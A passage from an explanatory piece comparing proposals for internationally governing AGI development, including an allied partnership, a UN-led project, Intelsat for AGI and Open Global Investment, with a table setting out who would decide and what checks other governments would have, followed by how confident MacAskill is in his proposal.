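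Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a national one on seven points. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says he does not mean to settle the debate.

The first-place ranking for preventing misuse seems too high. If the allies have no votes, keys or machines, their main power is to leave and take their money, researchers and chipmaking machinery with them. That threat would matter a great deal while the project was being built, but much less once it had produced an AI that could replace those researchers.

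### A project under the United Nations

A project run by the United Nations could give every country a voice and would be more likely to include China. MacAskill thinks it would be more legitimate than the coalition he proposes. He still prefers the coalition because the United States would probably refuse to join a UN project, authoritarian governments would have more influence over it, and disputes in the Security Council could prevent it from acting. The Soviet Union was able to block the American atomic plan there in 1946.

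The American government avoided the UN when it set up Intelsat because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks and that other countries would insist on one vote each. That rule would make a project more equal among states but very unequal among people. Forethought estimates that about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

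Bostrom doubts that a UN project could move fast enough to compete, or keep its secrets if it recruited from nearly 200 countries. A UN advisory body's 2024 report on AI recommended much smaller steps, including a scientific panel and help for countries with little AI expertise.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment | Allied partnership | UN-led project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would decide | The United States on most matters, with a supermajority for major ones | Company directors, within the host country's laws | The American government, after consulting allies | Member states, under rules still to be agreed |
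| What other governments could do | Vote, withhold their part of the key, use an off-switch | Vote their shares, regulate at home, seize local data centres | Object or leave | Vote, and possibly veto |
| Where the machines would be | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Mostly in the host country, with some abroad | In the United States | Not settled |
| Rival projects | Members ban them | Allowed in one version, suppressed in the other | Last in line for new chips | Would need a separate ban |
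| China | Could join later | Could buy shares | Excluded | Included |

A UN project might protect the most people if governments could agree to it, but agreement seems unlikely while the United States is ahead. Of the other three proposals, Intelsat for AGI gives foreign governments the most power to stop the project from inside, while the version of Open Global Investment with several companies gives them the best chance of an alternative outside it. A few allied ministers with keys and off-switches are probably a better check on an American president than ministers with a right to be consulted. For people in countries that had not joined, a rival developer might be more useful than either kind of check.

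### How confident MacAskill is

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible way to govern the move to superintelligence. His main doubts are that it would be an unusual form of government, that it might be slow and badly run, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. Hadshar, who helped edit his proposal, leaned against a single Western project in her 2024 note with Tom Davidson.

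MacAskill has since become more hesitant. In a footnote to the newsletter version, he writes that he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI research will speed itself up only modestly. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial pressure will lead companies to make their AI do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because the monopoly's main purpose was to let one careful developer slow down during a sudden and dangerous advance.

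MacAskill is more confident that someone should work out the best version in advance. Political opinion could change quickly after a shock, and leaders might then adopt whatever plan was available. Intelsat went from an American law to a signed agreement in only two years, although American officials had given little thought beforehand to how it would work. In a scenario from another note in the series, governments would have only a month to draft the treaties they needed, while the United States paused frontier development after AI passed certain thresholds.
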